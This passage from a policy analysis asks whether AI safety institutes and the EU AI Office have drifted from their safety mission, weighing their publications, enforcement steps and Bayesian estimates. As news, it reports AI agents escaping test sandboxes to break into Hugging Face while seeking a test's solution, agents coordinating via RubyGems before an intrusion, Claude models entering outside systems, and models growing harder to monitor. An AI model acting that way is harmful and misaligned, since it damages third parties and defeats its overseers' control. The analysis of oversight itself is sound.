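The institute's own results support this. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had continued to improve at "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a system to find hidden text, and had improved significantly at simulated attacks with many steps. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) says the institute found Mythos substantially more capable of cyber offence than any model it had tested before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the multi-step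 simulations.

In May the institute published an estimate of the speed of change, based on the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. The length had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported. The difference is large:

growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

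Tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and 5.3 times as long if it doubles every five. The strongest models released after February improved even faster.

Ministers took the results seriously. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that new models were becoming capable of work that used to need their expertise, including finding weaknesses.

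The institute called its set of cyber tasks "narrow". It also found that models succeed more often when testers allow them more computing power, so part of a measured improvement can come from more generous tests. An institute that looks harder for hacking skills will also find more of them, which makes the evidence somewhat circular. The wave of AI-assisted attacks in November is better evidence that the abilities are real because it happened outside the laboratory, but it came too late to explain research published in the spring.

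The rival explanation is that Kyle's emphasis on security in February 2025 took a year to show up in publications, about as long as one would expect for new research. The institute's test of seven models on two specially built networks appeared before its Mythos results. Such networks take time to build, so someone must have decided to invest in cyber testing before Mythos arrived. They may have been following the minister's priorities or may have seen the trend early.

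Timing alone therefore cannot separate the two causes. Other patterns are more informative.

| Pattern | If new capabilities caused the cyber work | If ministers narrowed the institute | Record to autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes abroad | They start similar work at about the same time | They need not change | The US and British institutes jointly tested the cyber skills of a model called Kimi K3; Japan's cabinet ordered similar evaluations |
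| Loss of control | Work continues or grows as models become more autonomous | Work shrinks | It grew |
| Persuasion and other social harms | Work continues as long as models improve at them | Work shrinks whatever models can do | Fewer posts in 2026, but numbers are small |
| Crimes that need no advanced model | No particular increase | Work grows | New posts in 2025, soon after the announcement |

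The growth in work on loss of control is the strongest evidence for the capability explanation, since a minister who wanted only security would have had little reason to allow it. The work on crime suggests the minister's influence, because Mythos's new abilities do little to explain research on abusive images or simple fraud. Both causes seem to have shaped the research, but on different subjects.

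Social harms offer the best future test of whether the institute's research follows model capabilities or ministers' priorities. If models keep becoming more persuasive and the institute publishes no more on persuasion while its cyber work continues to grow, new capabilities will no longer be enough to explain its choice of subjects. A slowdown in models' hacking ability would be equally informative, because an institute guided by capabilities should then move some of its cyber researchers to other subjects, while one guided by ministers would not.

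### What Japan's institute published

J-AISI mainly writes for companies, so its record is very different. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, dated 31 March 2026, defines AI safety broadly to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and counts physical, psychological and economic harm among the risks. Bias therefore remains within J-AISI's stated scope, after Britain had ruled it out as a focus.

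An AI safety body's publications can be sorted by purpose. Safety publications help organisations prevent harm from AI systems, promotional ones help them adopt or sell AI, and some publications do both.

| Publication | Date | Purpose | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to evaluating AI safety, version 1.10 | March 2025 | Safety | Sets out what to check, now including systems that handle images or sound as well as text |
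| Guide to red teaming, version 1.10 | March 2025 | Safety | Explains how to attack one's own system to find weaknesses |
| Survey of known attacks on AI systems | March 2025 | Safety, mainly security | Collects attacks described in published research |
| Open-source evaluation tool and data | September 2025 | Safety | Turns the two guides into tests that companies can run |
| Report on AI's effects on society | October 2025 | Safety | Extends the subject from users to society as a whole |
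| Guidebook on data quality, version 1.01 | December 2025 | Both | Better data reduces errors and makes AI more useful |
| Guidance on responding to AI incidents | January 2026 | Safety | Assumes that incidents will happen and aims to limit the damage |
| Two guides for chief AI officers | March 2026 | Both | Combine controls on risk with advice on getting value from AI |

The guides for chief AI officers go furthest toward promoting AI. J-AISI wrote them for private companies that want to appoint an executive in charge of AI. They are meant to help companies balance maximum return on investment with responsible use, and to "steadily advance AI adoption". They also cover audits, oversight and legal compliance. A company could use them to avoid deploying a badly tested system or to deploy new systems faster.

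The two mixed items are among the three most recent publications in the table. That could be the start of a move toward adopters, but J-AISI has also revised its older safety guides and issued new incident guidance, and its founders had already linked safety with competitiveness. J-AISI describes itself as a technical team that specialises in safety, and says it also covers how to use AI because this makes its work easier for users to take up.

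Some of J-AISI's other activities are more openly promotional. A working group of more than 30 organisations tries out safety assessments in areas such as robotics and healthcare. Its stated aims are to spread such assessments and promote the use of AI. J-AISI also helped to form an expert committee on conformity assessment, the checking of products against standards, "with the goal of formulating a winning scenario for Japan". Helping domestic firms succeed is a promotional aim, even if the resulting standards make products safer.

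The AI Guidelines for Business, updated in April 2025 and March 2026, are listed among J-AISI's achievements. But two ministries announced the 2025 version, and J-AISI and the industry ministry jointly run the study group that keeps the guidelines up to date. Counting the guidelines as J-AISI's own work would exaggerate both its output and its freedom to choose subjects.

The gaps in J-AISI's publications also differ from those in Britain's. None of the publications has loss of control as its main subject, and none reports J-AISI's own tests of a named advanced model. An analyst using the British coding list would record zero for both, but this matches J-AISI's founding plan to do no research and development. J-AISI now plans to start building facilities for outside evaluation of AI, which should eventually allow it to test how people could abuse the most advanced models.

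### Singapore, South Korea and India

Singapore's clearest published record is its joint work with other countries. The international network of institutes released reports on its second and third joint tests at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, and Singapore's institute hosts detailed versions on its website. One test evaluated language models in many languages, and the other tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Singapore has also run an international red-teaming challenge, in which J-AISI and Japanese security companies took part in January 2026.

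A narrow focus on security could easily exclude work like the test in many languages. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language, or give poorer safety advice to people who speak a less common language. The test of agents covers both security and accidental harm, since an agent can leak a customer's data without anyone attacking it. Neither test supports a claim that Singapore's institute had turned to promotion.

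Joint reports are poor evidence about any single member. The British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes all list the same exercises among their own work, so adding up their lists would count each exercise three times. Singapore's participation is also better evidence that it is willing to cooperate than that it chooses its subjects independently, because the members had to agree on what to test.

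The joint record contains much less about the South Korean and Indian institutes. In February 2026 the network met in India, alongside the AI Impact Summit, and released a document on points of agreement and open problems in evaluating AI. It met in Seoul in July to continue work on good practice in evaluation. Both meetings belong under standards and reflect the work of the whole network. To judge whether either institute has drifted, an analyst would have to code that institute's own publications since its founding, including those in Korean and those of the Indian institute's partner universities.

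## Enforcement actions and the power to act

Counting investigations, orders and fines can reveal drift only in a body with the legal power to take such steps. The British institute has never fined a company because it has no power to, so the absence of fines is not evidence that it has drifted from its founding purpose. The EU's AI Office does have enforcement powers, so a long period without using them could mean that officials have given up on part of their job.

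### From informal contact to a fine

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can raise the pressure on a company in stages.

| Step | What the Commission does | What the company risks | Publicly known use by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Talks to the company | Nothing, if it stays silent | Contact with OpenAI and Anthropic since July |
| Simple request for information | Asks in writing for documents and answers | A fine for false or misleading answers | First requests in August |
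| Request by formal decision | Orders the company to answer | A fine for silence as well | None |
| Evaluation | Tests the model itself | Discovery of faults it did not report | None; test facilities in preparation |
| Corrective order | Tells the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Lost sales | None |
| Fine | Demands up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The money | None |

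The fixed sum of €15 million sets the maximum fine only for companies with yearly turnover below €500 million, because above that, 3% of turnover is the larger amount. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The later steps generally require more from the Commission. A request takes a few lawyers, while an evaluation takes engineers, computers and access to the model. Orders and fines also use up political capital. In July 2026 the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Because of this political risk, a fine on an American AI company would be strong evidence of the Commission's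 commitment to enforcement. The Google case also suggests that fear of Washington alone does not stop the Commission from acting.

Fines alone are too narrow a measure of enforcement. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its maker can prove compliance could hurt more than a single fine.

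### The AI Office's first four months

The duties of model makers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, a Commission official told Soares that the office would keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about break-ins by their models, before the public heard of them. Officials left open whether they would follow up "more formally", according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

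The office also opened three channels for reports from outside. Insiders at AI companies can write anonymously, and businesses that build on another company's model can complain about its maker. Members of the public can use a general complaints tool to report an AI system under the office's authority, but not a model maker's breach of the duties for general-purpose models. A low number of public complaints would therefore not show that model makers were complying with those duties.

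The first formal step came in late August. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, dated 26 August, the Commission sent two sets of requests:

- Some makers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after its release.
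- More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these were companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Sources disagree on the date and legal force of these requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which cannot be right if Euractiv reported them three days earlier. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, gives 24 August. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office titled them "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request faces a fine only after it receives a second one. The August requests were therefore formal, but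 near the bottom of the enforcement scale.

In September the Commission confirmed the requests, and a spokesperson took a sharper tone, saying it was high time for companies to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure facilities to test such models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These facilities are a better sign of intent than the spokesperson's tone, because without them the office would have to rely on companies' own reports.

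An example from the same month shows how incomplete those reports can be. OpenAI's agents had reportedly used RubyGems, a platform for software developers, to communicate before they broke into another company. The Commission knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it does not make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI may have broken the rule or judged that it did not apply.

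In October several outlets reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. They were probably describing the information requests the Commission had sent in August. The reports listed the same subjects (security, outside evaluation and monitoring), and the Commission had earlier refused to name the recipients, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a news agency report carried by cash.ch. An analyst who counted headlines would have recorded the requests twice, the second time as an investigation.

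A second round followed on 6 November, when the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received answers from all the companies in the first round and was still analysing them. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission lacked an overall picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press. She added that it could also open investigations, which implies that it had not yet done so.

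The November questions were more detailed. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions concern loss of control, which is part of the office's safety task, so they do not support the idea that the office had turned from supervising companies to promoting them.

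An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The Commission sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta that day about apps that produce such images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it sent them under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The requests therefore do not belong in a count of actions under the AI Act, although the AI Office will share enforcement of the ban with national authorities.

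After four months, the office had sent two rounds of questions but had taken no publicly known step that would force a company to change a model. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to use every enforcement measure, up to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the means to check those claims.

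### Axel Voss's complaint

The most prominent criticism came from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. He told a Politico podcast that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, and he thought the Commission's whole way of working was unsuited to such fast changes. Voss had been one of the Parliament's rapporteurs on the Act, according to Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen*, so he knows what it was meant to achieve. He also had little to gain politically from attacking his own side.

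Part of Voss's complaint is outside the office's control, because he wanted rules that would make AI companies liable for the harm their products cause, and only lawmakers can pass those. The rest of his complaint is about speed, and he made it about two months after the powers began.

The Commission does not appear to have answered Voss directly. The closest it came was in October, when Virkkunen said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. She said that the Act covers the whole life of a model and that the Commission could draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). She was defending the law, but Voss had mainly criticised how the Commission was using it.

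Slow enforcement may reflect a lack of staff rather than a lack of will. The New York Times reported in September that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, and the office's safety unit had only about 40 people (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If understaffing is the cause, the office should move faster once it has more staff and its own test facilities.

### The Hugging Face breach

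The best-known incident of 2026 tests both the limits of the law and the Commission's willingness to enforce it. On 9 July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in the system meant to isolate it, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was looking for the solution to its own test, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions.

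The incident led Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or services that required no password.

Whether the Act covers such events is disputed. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Experts cited by Euronews thought the Act did not apply, but a Commission official told Euronews that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

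A second legal obstacle is that the breach happened more than three weeks before the Commission could enforce the Act against model makers. A company could argue that officials have no right to punish conduct from July, even if they may ask about it in November.

The lack of a fine for this breach is therefore very weak evidence of drift. The Commission's reading of the law is slight evidence against it. Officials who wanted an excuse to do nothing could have accepted the experts' view that testing is exempt, but the Commission claimed authority over the incident and asked for more details. Claiming authority takes little effort, however, and the claim will be stronger evidence if the Commission defends it in a formal decision that a company can challenge in court.

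A better test of the Commission's willingness to act is whether it enforces a duty that nobody disputes. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and anyone can check whether a summary exists. If legal doubts are holding the Commission back, it should move quickly against companies that still publish nothing after the August requests. If it is slow there too, the testing exemption cannot be the reason. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply, so this check has to account for each model's release date.

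### The delay to the high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems used for decisions such as whom to hire or who gets a loan, and systems that are part of products such as medical devices and lifts.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
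| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Office did not make this decision and could not have prevented it. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, the European Parliament adopted it in June 2026 and the member states agreed to it. It became law on 27 July. A lack of enforcement against biased hiring software before December 2027 therefore results from legislation, and national authorities would have been responsible for most of that enforcement anyway.

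The delay is still relevant to the EU's priorities as a whole. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the reasons given in the law are that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The New York Times put the Act's slow implementation down partly to fears about competitiveness, and both explanations can be true. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, was also unhappy with the result, and wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time".

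The delay will have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is subject to the duties only if its maker later changes its design significantly. An employer could buy a hiring program in November 2027 and use it for years without the duties ever applying to it.

The lawmakers set fixed dates and did not link them to the publication of standards, so another postponement would need another law. It would also be harder to explain than the first, because the standards and the authorities should exist by then.

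The package also strengthened the AI Office. Mondaq's description of the office's role closely matches the wider powers the Commission proposed in 2025, so those powers seem to have survived the negotiations.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI law has been in force since 22 January 2026, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions. The absence of fines in 2026 therefore reflects official policy and is not evidence for or against mission drift. The head of the country's AI safety institute has said that the institute is not a regulator, so outsiders should look for enforcement at the science ministry and for research and testing at the institute.

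The words "at least" allow the government to extend the grace period. An extension to help small companies that are struggling with a particular rule would be fairly weak evidence of a change in priorities. An extension for all companies, with no stated reason or end date, would be much stronger evidence. The government amended the decree under the law in July 2026, so readers should check the current text before relying on the original terms.

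Japan's AI Act of 2025 contains no fines. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance or advice, and companies are expected to cooperate under the law. J-AISI therefore has no penalties to impose. Outsiders can check whether ministries give such advice after an incident, and whether they use J-AISI's tests when they do.

### Britain's voluntary model

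For a body without legal powers, the nearest equivalent to enforcement is access to models before release. An analyst should note which model the body tested, how long before release it had access, and whether the company switched off the model's safeguards for the tests. A week with a finished product gives a tester much less influence than two months with an early version. The analyst should then check whether the company changed the model or delayed its release because of what the body found.

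It is easier to show that a safety body had access to a model than that it influenced the developer. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and later published results, but these do not show that OpenAI changed anything in response. Companies may not disclose such changes, or may have already planned them, so the strongest evidence would be a dated statement from both the institute and the company about what the institute found and what the company then did.

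Loss of access doesn't prove drift either. The institute's staff could not have prevented the interruption in September, when Trump asked American companies to hold back their latest models.

The question of power also arises with ordinary social harms. An exchange in the British Parliament in May 2026 concerned sexualised images made with Grok, the AI tool on the platform X. The institute could test how easily a model produces such images, but only Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, had the job of ordering companies to prevent them. The EU had a similar division of labour. The Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, also under its law on platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Inaction by the AI safety body would not have meant that the state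 was ignoring the problem in either case.

By October the debate had turned to whether the British institute should have its own legal powers. The September episode is a good argument for them, since a legal duty to submit models for testing would not depend on a company's goodwill. But companies may volunteer less to a body that can punish them, which is also a worry in Germany. Britain also can't easily compel a company to hand over an unreleased model kept in the United States, though it can bar the model from its own market.

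Neither the government's October announcement nor its November amendment gave the institute any powers. That lack of powers isn't drift, because the institute's founders never meant it to regulate. If Parliament does give it powers, the change of mandate will be easy to date, and any assessment of its enforcement record should start from then.

### How long inaction must last

The early months of enforcement attract the most attention. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". A sensible date for a first review is 2 February 2027, six months from the start of the powers, though that is too early to reach a verdict.

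The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act gives a more realistic timescale for enforcement. It opened its first formal case under that law, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. An AI Office committed to enforcement could easily take as long.

The Bayesian method used for other indicators also works for silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committed regulator has a 5% chance each month of taking its first forceful step, such as a formal decision or a corrective order, and that a regulator that has drifted has a 1% chance. After t months without such a step, the evidence for drift is:

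likelihood ratio = (0.99 ÷ 0.95)^t

If the odds of drift start at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, they change as follows.

| Months of inaction | Likelihood ratio | Probability of drift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 28% |
| 12 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 24 | 2.7 | 47% |
| 36 | 4.4 | 60% |

Four months without enforcement action is only weak evidence of drift, and even two years is inconclusive. How much the inaction matters depends on how likely the analyst assumes a committed regulator and a drifted one would each be to act, so these probabilities should be set before the observation period begins. Months in which the body could not lawfully act should be excluded, because both kinds of regulator would have done nothing. For South Korea, the count can start only when the grace period ends. For disputed cases like the Hugging Face breach, it should start when a court or a new law confirms that the AI Office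 has authority.

Inaction becomes strong evidence of drift sooner when officials already know about a clear breach, because a committed regulator would be much more likely than a drifted one to act on it. If a committed regulator had a 20% chance of acting each month and a drifted one had a 2% chance, a year of inaction would have a likelihood ratio of about 11 and would raise the probability of drift from 25% to 79%. The missing summaries of training data are the best test of this kind. The Commission knew by August 2026 which companies had not published one. If some of them still have no summary and no legal excuse in August 2027, and have faced no formal decision, that will be stronger evidence of drift than several years without a fine for an incident that the Act may not cover.
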